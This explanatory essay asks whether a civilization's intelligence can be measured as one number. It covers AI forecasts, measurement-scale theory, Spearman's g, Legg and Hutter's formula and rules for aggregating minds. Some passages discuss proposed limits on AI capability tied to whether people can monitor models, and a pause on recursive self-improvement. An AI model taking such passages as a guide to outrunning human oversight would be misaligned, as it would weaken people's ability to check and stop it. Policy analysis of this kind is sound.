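# Can the total intelligence of a civilization be measured as one number?

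## What people claim when they say civilization is getting smarter

Aggregate intelligence is the combined ability of a civilization's people, institutions and machines to solve problems and reach goals. Psychologists have tested individuals for more than a century, and economists have long added up what countries produce, but no statistical office publishes a figure for a civilization's intelligence. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often assume that such a figure exists. Executives and researchers predict that AI will exceed human intelligence as a whole, or multiply it, and in November 2026 the heads of one leading AI company proposed limits on how far AI may pull ahead of people. These statements do not all refer to the same quantity, so readers need to identify which one each statement is about before they can judge it.

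### The forecasts and the proposed limit

Elon Musk has forecast at least three times that AI will overtake humanity as a whole. In April 2024, he expected AI to be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and guessed that the total of AI's "sort of sentient compute" would exceed all humans in five years (reprinted in Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). In Davos in January 2026, he predicted AI smarter than any human at the end of 2026 or in 2027, and AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively" in 2030 or 2031 (World Economic Forum transcript). That July, he told The Economist that AI may exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in about five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*).

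The dates slipped a little, but the change of wording matters more, because one of these forecasts could come true without the others. "Sentient compute" is an amount of hardware running something like a mind. "Smarter than all of humanity collectively" compares the performance of machines with that of some eight billion people. A "sum" makes sense only if one person's intelligence can be added to another's.

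Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI forecasts, counts Musk's 2024 prediction about single minds as a failure because smart people can still do many things that machines struggle with. He takes "smarter than any one human" to mean better at everything. Someone who took it to mean better at the hardest intellectual work could point to the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions the proof among the causes of the current alarm. The proof came too late to support the 2025 date, but it is relevant to the later one. Musk named no test, so his forecast doesn't settle which reading is right.

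In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Each AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The hardware that trained the model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. To convey the scale, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel winner. He wrote that such AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the shorter date as his "strong belief", which is firmer than what he wrote.

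Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could sit inside data centers than outside them, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. Comparing these two shares of the total requires expressing human thought and machine computation in the same unit.

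The most explicit calculation is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought. It concerns research effort, and informally measures AI's contribution by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to match it. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. According to the paper, the cost of running an AI model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the "population" of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Gains from improving models after their main training might raise that to 75-fold. The paper concludes that if the trends hold until AI research effort equals human research effort, the world would probably see a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

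On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a rule based on this kind of comparison in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles in a short commentary with the same title. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

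The proposal contains no number. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They do suggest a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had put it forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Altman and Brockman also say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes, who writes about learning technology, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little too harsh, because a threshold tied to monitoring would be meaningful if someone specified what successful monitoring is and how to test for it. Until someone does, each lab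 can decide for itself whether it has reached the threshold.

### Best mind, total, speed and rate of discovery

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could greatly exceed human ability. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom gives the example of a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. Bostrom explains this by comparing humans with other animals, whose minds fall short of ours for reasons other than slowness or small numbers.

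The collective form is closest to a civilization's total intelligence. Bostrom observed that the human population is at least a thousand times larger than in the Pleistocene, and that by that period's standards, humanity today might already count as approaching a collective superintelligence. On this view, a civilization can become much smarter without any individual in it becoming smarter.

Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could in time build the other two, so all three can eventually achieve the same things. This is plausible, but we would still need to know how much of one form equals a given amount of another. Amodei's country of geniuses combines all three. If his 50 million geniuses think at 10 to 100 times human speed, as in his definition, the country does as many hours of thinking in a day as 500 million to 5 billion people working at human speed. Whether that total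 is meaningful depends on the work. More copies help with a search that splits into separate cases, but a long argument in which each step depends on the one before it needs speed, and extra copies hardly help. If a problem is beyond the minds working on it, adding copies or speed may not help at all.

A claim about the best single mind becomes a claim about the total only after someone says how many copies are running and how their efforts combine. For example, Musk's 2024 forecast gave two dates, the end of 2025 and April 2029. He estimated that AI hardware was growing about tenfold every nine months, which would multiply it roughly 28,000 times between those dates. At that rate, if only headcount matters, AI would already have needed to equal nearly 300,000 people at the end of 2025 to match eight billion by April 2029. Better software would lower the requirement. But headcount is a poor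 measure for both people and AI, because eight billion people do not all work on one question, and copies of one model may repeat each other's mistakes.

On a single task, the two comparisons can coincide. No mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis since it was posed in 1859, so when AI proved it, AI surpassed the profession's combined efforts on that problem. This does not imply that AI is now more intelligent than humanity in general.

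The rate of discovery is another quantity, and it depends on more than the amount of thinking. The Forethought paper predicts the largest acceleration in fields where researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It predicts less acceleration in high-energy physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A civilization could do far more thinking and still wait years for the result of a clinical trial.

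### What counts as intelligence, and who counts as the civilization

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed (Brock 2026, *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*). They summarized intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition of aggregate intelligence as the ability to solve problems and reach goals is similar. Its advantage is that an observer can, at least in principle, check whether a problem was solved. But it leaves out consciousness and the wisdom to choose good goals, so a civilization could score higher on it while using its abilities worse. To turn it into a single number, someone must also decide which goals and environments count and how much weight each gets.

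The essayist Brock argues that even if people agreed on a definition of intelligence, they would still need to justify assuming that it comes in amounts. His objection applies most strongly to claims that include a multiplier. Historians can examine the claim that present-day civilization can solve more kinds of problems than the Roman Empire could, but the claim that it is "a thousand times smarter" also depends on intelligence coming in amounts.

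In these claims, civilization means all of present humanity together with its institutions, stored knowledge and tools. The claims differ on whether to count AI as part of it. Forecasters who predict that civilization will become ten or a thousand times smarter include AI in the total. Musk treats AI as separate when he compares it with humanity, as do Altman and Brockman when they write of AI "relative to people". A scientist who works with an AI assistant all day doesn't fit neatly into either approach.

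The proposed limits depend on what "people" means. In a statement that Landymore quotes, Altman wrote that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". If "people" means people equipped with the latest AI, every new model raises human capabilities and so helps to loosen its own limit. If it means people without AI, human capabilities will barely grow in a decade. "People" might also mean the best expert, the average adult, or an institution with thousands of staff, and a limit set relative to one of these could be very lax or very strict relative to another.

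### Inputs and outputs, levels and rates

Some of these claims are about the inputs to thinking, such as people, working hours, chips and electricity. Others are about its outputs, such as goods, proofs, medicines and correct decisions. OpenAI has described intelligence in both ways. Altman wrote in the essay *Three Observations* that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The company's charter defines artificial general intelligence by its output, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brock quotes and criticizes both passages.

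Under Altman's rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds one equal step. An analyst who counts chips would report that AI had become ten times larger, while one who applies the logarithm would report the same change as one more step. Neither figure shows what the AI can now accomplish. Outputs are closer to what people care about, but they depend on more than ability. In Brock's example, a translator's rates fall when machine translation arrives, although she is no less intelligent than before.

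The Forethought paper makes a much larger claim about inputs than about outputs. Research effort growing 25-fold a year would grow more than 15,000-fold in three years, but the paper concludes only that the rate of technological progress would be a little over ten times the historical one. Quoting the growth in effort as growth in civilization's achievements would greatly overstate that conclusion.

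Level and rate are just as easy to confuse. The same paper states that AI's cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's. This compares growth rates of about 2,400 percent and 4 percent a year, not how much of the world's thinking AI does today. Suppose AI now supplied one thousandth as much research effort as humans do. If its effort grew 25-fold each year, it would reach 2.5 percent of today's human effort after one year, about 60 percent after two, and more than fifteen times that effort after three. Someone who tracked only the level would see little for most of that period and then a sudden reversal. The growth rate would stay the same throughout, so it couldn't show on its own whether AI was three years or ten from overtaking humans.

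The two proposals that AI companies made at the end of November 2026 also differ in this way. OpenAI's limit applies to AI's level of capability relative to people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that includes "speed limits" against full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds better versions of itself without human involvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

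The main practical advantage of a waiting period is that it needs no scale of intelligence, since anyone can count days. But it limits only how often one model may help build the next, not how large each improvement may be. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year. A limit on the level of intelligence would catch a single very large jump, if someone could measure it.

### The candidate measures and their two uses

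Five kinds of measure might express a civilization's intelligence as one number. The first is computing capacity, or how many operations per second the world's chips, and on some estimates its brains, can perform. The second is economic output, the quantity of goods and services the civilization produces. The third is the number of problems it has solved, including proofs, discoveries and inventions. The fourth comes from psychologists, who have given groups varied sets of tasks and scored each group as if it were a single test-taker. The fifth comes from AI researchers, who give individual models a single score, either by combining results on many benchmarks or from a quantity such as perplexity.

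People want such a number for two purposes, and a measure can serve one but not the other. One purpose is forecasting, which requires a quantity with a reliable past record and a known connection to later outcomes, such as faster growth or more discoveries. The measure can be crude as long as that connection holds.

Oversight has to be judged separately, by how much consequential AI work people can check, how reliably they detect problems, and how fast they can stop them. A thought experiment in the Forethought paper separates oversight from intelligence. The century after 1925 is compressed into ten years, but people think no faster than they did. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. By the paper's calculation, the effect is the same as if technology had advanced at its actual pace while everyone was awake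 for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Nobody has become less intelligent, and the civilization discovers things ten times faster, but its leaders have a tenth of the time to notice a mistake.

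## What "N times smarter" requires of a scale

A forecast that civilization will become ten times smarter is a claim about a ratio, which requires more of a scale than a ranking does. A chess grandmaster clearly plays better than a beginner, but we can't say whether she plays five or fifty times better until we decide what to count. Counting games won against a standard opponent would give a different multiple than counting positions examined per minute. The problem is harder for a civilization because its abilities are far more varied than a chess player's.

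### Rankings, equal steps and ratios

The usual classification of scales grew out of a dispute about whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on the question in 1932, and its 19 members still disagreed when they issued their final report in 1940. The report used a scale of loudness as its test case. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped create that scale, thought the members disagreed mainly about the meaning of "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he proposed sorting scales by how freely we can rewrite their numbers without losing information.

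In Stevens's classification, a *nominal scale* uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. An *ordinal scale* gives only a ranking, so we may replace its numbers with any others that keep the same order. An *interval scale* has equal steps but no natural zero, so we may multiply all its numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A *ratio scale*, such as length or weight, has equal steps and a natural zero, so we may only multiply by a positive constant, as when we convert feet to inches. A statement about scores means something only if it stays true after every change the scale permits.

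Suppose a test gives three successive generations of a research group scores of 50, 75 and 100. If the test establishes only a ranking, we may just as well square the scores or take their logarithms:

| Version of the scores | Oldest | Middle | Newest | Newest divided by oldest | Second step compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 75 | 100 | 2 | Equal |
| Squares | 2,500 | 5,625 | 10,000 | 4 | 40 percent larger |
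| Logarithms (base 10) | 1.70 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 1.18 | 29 percent smaller |

All three rows put the generations in the same order, but the newest generation is twice, four times or 1.18 times as good as the oldest, depending on the row. Other changes of scale that preserve the order could produce any ratio above one. The last column matters just as much for forecasts about AI, because progress looks steady in the first row, accelerating in the second and slowing in the third. A ranking gives us no reason to prefer one row to another.

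An interval scale can show whether progress is accelerating, but it doesn't fix the ratio between two values. When the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles. In Fahrenheit, the same rise is from 50 to 68, a ratio of 1.36. Comparisons of changes are the same in both units, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 15 in Fahrenheit too. With an interval scale of intelligence, a forecaster could say that AI improved twice as much this year as last year, but not that it became twice as intelligent.

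Altman's rule, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, gives at best a scale of this second kind. If one model has 1,000 units of resources and another has 1,000,000, the logarithms are 3 and 6, so the second model seems twice as intelligent. If we measure the same resources in units a tenth the size, the logarithms become 4 and 7. The difference is still 3, but the ratio falls to 1.75, although neither model has changed. So even if the rule is right, it lets us compare differences in intelligence but not say that one model is "N times smarter" than another.

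Stevens listed intelligence scales as examples of ordinal scales, along with scales for the hardness of minerals and the quality of leather. He added that intelligence scales are meant to approximate interval scales, and that psychologists have no need to define zero intelligence. That is reasonable for sorting pupils or recruits, but the claim that AI will make civilization ten times smarter requires a defined zero.

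Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson objected to statistical software that relies on his categories, arguing that using them this way ignores both the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal scores, which his rules forbid, often gives fruitful results. But this dispute is about how strictly to restrict averages and correlations. Even if averaging rankings is allowed, rankings still lack the natural zero that "N times smarter" requires.

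### What makes an attribute a quantity

Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things by a consistent rule. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, objected that a rule for producing numbers is not enough, because the attribute itself must have the right structure. The mathematician Otto Hölder described that structure in 1901. Any two amounts of a quantity are either equal or differ by a further amount of the same quantity. Amounts combine to the same total in any order or grouping. There is always another amount between any two different amounts, and the series has no gaps. Hölder proved that if an attribute meets these conditions, any amount of it equals some positive number times any other amount, so "three times as much" has a definite meaning.

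With lengths, we can check part of this directly. If one rod exactly spans two shorter rods laid end to end, it must still span them after we swap their order. Michell insisted that calling an attribute a quantity is an empirical claim that could be false, so scientists have to test it before they design instruments. He did not require the test to involve physically joining things. We can't lay densities end to end, for example, and the evidence that density is a quantity is indirect.

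Michell charged that psychologists built instruments without first testing whether the things they measured were quantities. Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in 1860, counted just noticeable differences between stimuli and treated each as one unit of sensation. Michell described an experiment that could have proved Fechner wrong. Suppose listeners judge that the step in loudness from tone A to tone B equals the step from D to E, and that the step from B to C equals the step from E to F. If differences in loudness add up, the same listeners must also judge that the step from A to C equals the step from D to F. If they don't, loudness has no units to count. Michell acknowledged a small tradition of experiments on such questions, mostly about sensation, and a theory from 1964 that allows indirect tests. Most of the field, including the people who built intelligence tests,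 used neither. In one university library he found 44 psychology books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used a version of Stevens's formula, and none gave the definition that physicists use.

IQ scores have no true zero, so the ratio between two scores depends on the scale testers choose. A score measures how far a person is from the average of a reference group. Testers set the average at 100 and usually make 15 points equal one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. A score of 140 is then about 2.7 standard deviations above average, and 70 is two below. If the testers had chosen an average of 500 and 100 points per standard deviation, the same two people would score 767 and 300, and one would seem more than two and a half times as intelligent as the other instead of twice. IQ is also a poor measure of a civilization's progress, because the average would still be 100 if everybody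 improved and the testers updated their reference group.

Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which others. Corundum, at 9, is about twice as hard as topaz, at 8, while diamond, at 10, is about four times as hard as corundum. Anyone who read the Mohs numbers as amounts would conclude that diamond is only 11 percent harder than corundum. The comparison illustrates his point about IQ well, but it also shows the point's limit. We can state those multiples only because there is another way to measure hardness in amounts, which the scratch test can't do.

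Intelligence might become measurable the way temperature did. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, separates two complaints that critics often confuse. One is that a particular test yields only a ranking, and the other is that the attribute itself can only be ranked. The history of temperature supports this distinction. Early instruments showed only whether something was warmer or colder. Physicists took centuries to develop reliable thermometers, which they did by connecting temperature with other quantities, shielding their instruments from disturbances such as air pressure, and checking whether their predictions came true. Larroulet Philippi finds that Michell's later arguments for the second complaint depend on a description of psychological attributes that optimists need not accept, but adds that the optimists still have to show that they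 can measure these attributes quantitatively. That seems right. "Ten times smarter" may one day have a quantitative meaning, but a forecaster who uses the phrase now relies on measurement work that nobody has done.

Temperatures also can't be added to get a meaningful total. Medieval followers of Aristotle pointed out that two hot bodies brought into contact do not make a greater heat, whereas two lengths placed together make a greater length. They wrongly concluded that heat could not be quantified, but mixing two cups of water at 20 degrees still gives water at 20 degrees, not 40. Similarly, a perfect scale for individual minds could let us say how much more able one person is than another without giving us a total for the two together.

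### Spearman's general factor

The best evidence that intelligence has a single dimension comes from a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. Children's scores on one mental test helped predict their scores on quite different tests. Spearman inferred that all intellectual activities share a common function, and he extracted a statistical factor from the scores, now known as *g*, to represent it. Researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern, which is a serious argument against the view that intelligence is only a collection of separate skills.

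The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered a rival explanation for this pattern. If the mind contained 1,000 small, independent abilities and every test drew on a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250 abilities, and people's scores on the two would correlate at about 0.5. A statistician who analyzed these scores would find a strong general factor, even though the mind contained no general ability. The factor would still help predict how someone will do on the next test, but it would summarize overlap between tests, and a different selection of tests could change it.

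Even on Spearman's interpretation, the factor doesn't give a ratio. Michell noted that Spearman's checks concerned how many abilities a task involves and could not show whether any of those abilities is a quantity. Analysts usually set the average factor score at zero and the standard deviation at one, so a person of average ability scores zero without having zero ability. Because the factor comes from correlations, it reflects differences between people. If every person in a population gained the same number of points on every test, the correlations would not change, and the factor would not reflect the gain. Researchers have extracted similar factors from the scores of groups and of AI models, and those also lack a natural zero.

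Abilities that go together in people may also not go together in machines. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess, whereas a person that good at chess could also learn draughts.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to avoid dependence on human tests altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned their definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

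$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Each μ is an environment, a task or game that responds to those actions. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an agent that detects the bias can do better. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in a given environment.

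The remaining term, *K*(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence, and they chose these weights to reward it. For example, a person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and predicts 58.

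The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it collects reward in hardly any environment except chess. It scores below a crude program that only records which actions have led to reward. AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable possibility, gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. A computer also couldn't calculate the scores exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

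Ratios of the formula's scores do not give "N times smarter" a sensible meaning. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which uses a slightly different version of the formula, shows that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. With those weights, no agent, including AIXI, can be even twice as intelligent as the random agent, let alone a thousand times. The bottom of the scale is also a poor zero point for intelligence. An agent gets the lowest possible score by avoiding reward as skillfully as AIXI collects it, so a score near zero indicates expert failure rather than an absence of ability.

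The weights cause more trouble than the endpoints. A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, more technically, on the *reference machine* that runs it. Switching machines changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so a translator of only 20 bits can change that weight by a factor of about a million, even though 20 bits hardly matter to the length of a million-bit program.

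Leike and Hutter used this to overturn the rankings. They considered an environment in which one of two possible first actions brings full reward forever and the other brings none. A suitable reference machine gives this single environment 99.9 percent of the weight. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. They proved that every agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, ranks almost at the top under some reference machine, and that AIXI ranks almost at the bottom under some reference machine.

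These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require the chosen machine to have a short translator to some approved one, but then the result would depend on which machine we approve.

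Critics have also attacked the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet those that take 100 or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score. This bias is awkward for measuring a civilization, because much of what distinguishes a modern one is its success at very complicated tasks. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects simplicity as a basis for the weights. The formula is therefore useful for making the choice of tasks and weights explicit, but someone still has to choose them.

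### Many abilities, or none to rank

The word "intelligence" may mislead us into looking for a single quantity. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in a 2011 parody on Overcoming Bias. *The Betterness Explosion* imagines someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized, and also better at improving the theory. After a few rounds, this person might rule the world. Nobody worries about this, because we have little reason to think that good hair, good jokes and good investments share a secret that such a theory could reveal. Hanson argued that "intelligence", as people apply it to machines, companies or nations, means little more than mental betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, and making it broadly smarter means improving many of them. He allowed for one exception, which is that taking a drugged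 person off the drug improves nearly everything they do at once.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias replied that the parody was unfair, because nobody has suggested a common mechanism behind better tea and better cars, whereas mental abilities might well have one. AI development since 2011 gives that reply some support, since developers have made language models better at programming, mathematics and medical questions partly by using more data and computing power for all of them. This broad improvement over several years doesn't refute Hanson's case against the fear that one machine would suddenly take over the world, but it does suggest that general methods for improving many capabilities together are less rare than he thought.

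Hanson's view does not rule out measurement, because a bundle of many capabilities can still have an index, just as a household's shopping can have a total price. But the shopping has a total because each item has a price, and mental capabilities have no prices. Whoever builds the index has to choose the weights, and two reasonable people may choose different ones.

The philosopher Tim Crane rejects even the ranking. In the interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), he says that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. We use it to judge how well someone thinks or acts, and the standard varies with the context. A person may be poor at logic but good at understanding other people. Crane sees no hidden nature of intelligence for scientists to discover, and hence no single scale for people, machines and animals, with the philosopher David Chalmers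 at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He concludes that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence either.

Crane is right that a ranking requires more than people usually notice, because any two things on an ordinal scale must be comparable. If one group is better at mathematics and another at settling disputes, we can't rank them until we decide how much each ability counts. But in his own example, Chalmers outperforms the bacterium on any intellectual task we could set, so no choice of weights would reverse the order. When one side does better on every task, "smarter" has a clear meaning without a common scale. This gives a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked but is enough for the idea of superintelligence. Bostrom defined collective superintelligence by performance across many general fields, which doesn't require a hidden nature behind the performance, though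 someone does have to list the fields.

Brock's objection to speaking of amounts is more limited. He applies it to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who likened three successive models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler and expected progress to continue in a straight line. Brock answers that grades are stages human children happen to pass through in order, and nothing makes the distances between them equal. The table of scores above has the same fault. His criticism seems sound, and it puts the burden of proof on the forecaster, but it doesn't show that the forecaster can't meet it.

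Brock also discusses an attempt to meet this requirement with money. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly treated artificial general intelligence as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit has a unit and a zero, so "ten times the profit" is meaningful. But as Brock says, a firm could earn that sum from a product that nobody would call a mind. Equating intelligence with profit in a contract therefore doesn't give intelligence a ratio scale.

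### The equivalent number

The most promising way to make sense of "N times smarter" is to ask how many copies of an earlier civilization it would take to match the present one on a stated set of tasks in a stated time. This *equivalent number* avoids the question of what intelligence is. Because it is a count, it has a natural zero, and ten is twice five. Forethought's informal measure of AI research, the number of remote human researchers needed to match it, is also an equivalent number.

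Engineers once solved a similar problem for machines. taylor.town's *100,000,000 CROWPOWER and no horses on the moon* reprints a 1702 passage in which the inventor Thomas Savery advertised his steam engine by the number of horses it could replace at raising water. James Watt later fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, or about 746 watts. A mine owner could use the number without a theory of how horses work. The measure works because the task divides easily, so two horses raise twice as much water as one, and because the work done (the water's weight times the height it is raised) has its own ratio scale.

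Even so, the number of horses Savery's engine could replace depended on the terms of the comparison. It could do the work of two horses pulling together, but an owner who wanted that work done around the clock had to keep ten or twelve. To say how many earlier people would match a civilization, we must likewise specify whether those people may sleep, how long they have, and which tools and books they start with.

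The method also lets researchers test additivity, as Michell asked psychologists to do. Suppose one generation of AI models matches ten copies of its predecessor on some set of tasks, and the next generation matches ten copies of that one. If equivalent numbers behave like ratios, the newest generation should match 100 copies of the oldest, which researchers could test by running the copies. If the numbers don't multiply, for instance because 100 copies interfere with one another more than ten do, "100 times" would have no stable meaning even on a fixed set of tasks.

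A harder problem is that the number changes with the tasks. Suppose a newer group of researchers calculates 1,000 times as fast as an older group but conducts interviews only twice as fast. The newer group is equivalent to 1,000 copies of the older group on calculation alone, and to two copies on interviews alone. If the newer group spends half of its day on each, it completes calculations that would take the older group 500 days and interviews that would take it one day. Matching that output in a day would take 501 copies of the older group, even if they shared the work perfectly. But if the tasks are instead what the older group completes in a day split evenly between the two, the newer group does the calculations in almost no time and the interviews in a quarter of a day. It finishes about four times as fast, so about four copies of the older group would match it.

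Both answers assume the same abilities and an even split of each group's time. They differ because the newer group gets far more calculation done in half a day than the older group does. Real civilizations are likely to show the same effect, since people do more of whatever has become easy. A forecaster who uses the mix of tasks from a future full of AI can get a very large multiple, while one who uses the tasks people need done today may get a small one. Neither forecaster is mistaken, but a reader who hears only "501 times" can't tell which mix of tasks was used.

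The equivalent number can also fail to exist. A SpaceX Starship produces more than 100 million horsepower, but the taylor.town essay observes that 100 million horses probably couldn't pull a sleigh into orbit. It also asks whether 100 million crows, or 100 people of average ability, could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Perhaps the people would only need more time or more combined memory. But they may lack something essential, in which case no number of them would be enough. The same doubt arises whenever the earlier minds can't take some necessary step, because every copy gets stuck there.

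For whole civilizations, the time limit can determine how many copies of one would match another, and whether any number would. Fermat's Last Theorem dates from 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. If copies of the world of 1637 had one month, probably no number of them would find a proof, because they would first have to invent a great deal of mathematics, much of which builds on earlier results. If they had 357 years, one copy would be enough, since that is how long our own world took.

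The one-month case has no ratio, so calling the number infinite would wrongly suggest a comparison. Euclid's condition is that two magnitudes have a ratio only if each, multiplied enough times, can exceed the other. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) builds on this condition to argue that ordinary numbers may be unable to represent intelligence faithfully. Suppose there could be an endless series of minds, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another mind significantly more intelligent than all of them. If numerical scores kept this order, the scores in the series would all have to stay below the score of that other mind, so the steps between them would shrink towards zero. Progress would seem to slow down even though each mind was still a significant advance on the one before.

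Alexander says only that such a series is plausible, and it has to be infinite for the argument to work. Any finite list of civilizations in a definite order fits on a number line. In practice, then, the problem is Euclid's simpler condition, which can fail with just two civilizations and one task. Calculating the number only from tasks that the earlier civilization could do in the time allowed would leave out the achievements that most set the later one apart. It would be better to publish that number with a list of the tasks that no quantity of earlier minds could have managed.

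## How to add up many minds

Even with a perfect scale for individual minds, measuring a civilization's total intelligence would require an *aggregation rule*, a formula that combines the abilities of many minds into one number. Adding the scores is one such rule, but it is wrong for many tasks.

### The sum, the best member or the weakest

In 1972, the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. In an *additive* task, such as a tug-of-war, the group's result is the sum of what its members do. In a *disjunctive* task, such as a logic puzzle, the group gives one answer and can do as well as its most capable member. In a *conjunctive* task, such as climbing on a shared rope, the group can do no better than its weakest member. *Task performance*, a set of university lecture notes on this scheme, adds *compensatory* tasks, in which a group averages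 its members' judgments so that errors cancel out.

The choice of rule can change which group comes first. In this example, each number is the amount of work one member can do in an hour:

| Group | Members | Sum | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| C | Ten members at 3 each | 30 | 3 | 3 |

Group C wins if the task is additive, B if it is disjunctive, and A if it is conjunctive.

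The rules also give very different results as the population grows. A thousand times as many equally able people can do a thousand times as much additive work, but they help much less on a disjunctive task. If ability follows a normal curve, the best of a thousand people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1. On a conjunctive task, growth makes failure more likely. If a process has 100 steps and each works 99 percent of the time, the whole process succeeds 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 steps, it succeeds less than once in 20,000 attempts.

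A civilization faces all of these tasks at once. Harvesting is mostly additive, finding a proof is mostly disjunctive, and keeping dangerous viruses inside laboratories is conjunctive, because one leak may be enough to start a pandemic. If a civilization added many more minds of the same quality, it could therefore produce far more, find somewhat better ideas and become less safe, and no single total would show all three changes.

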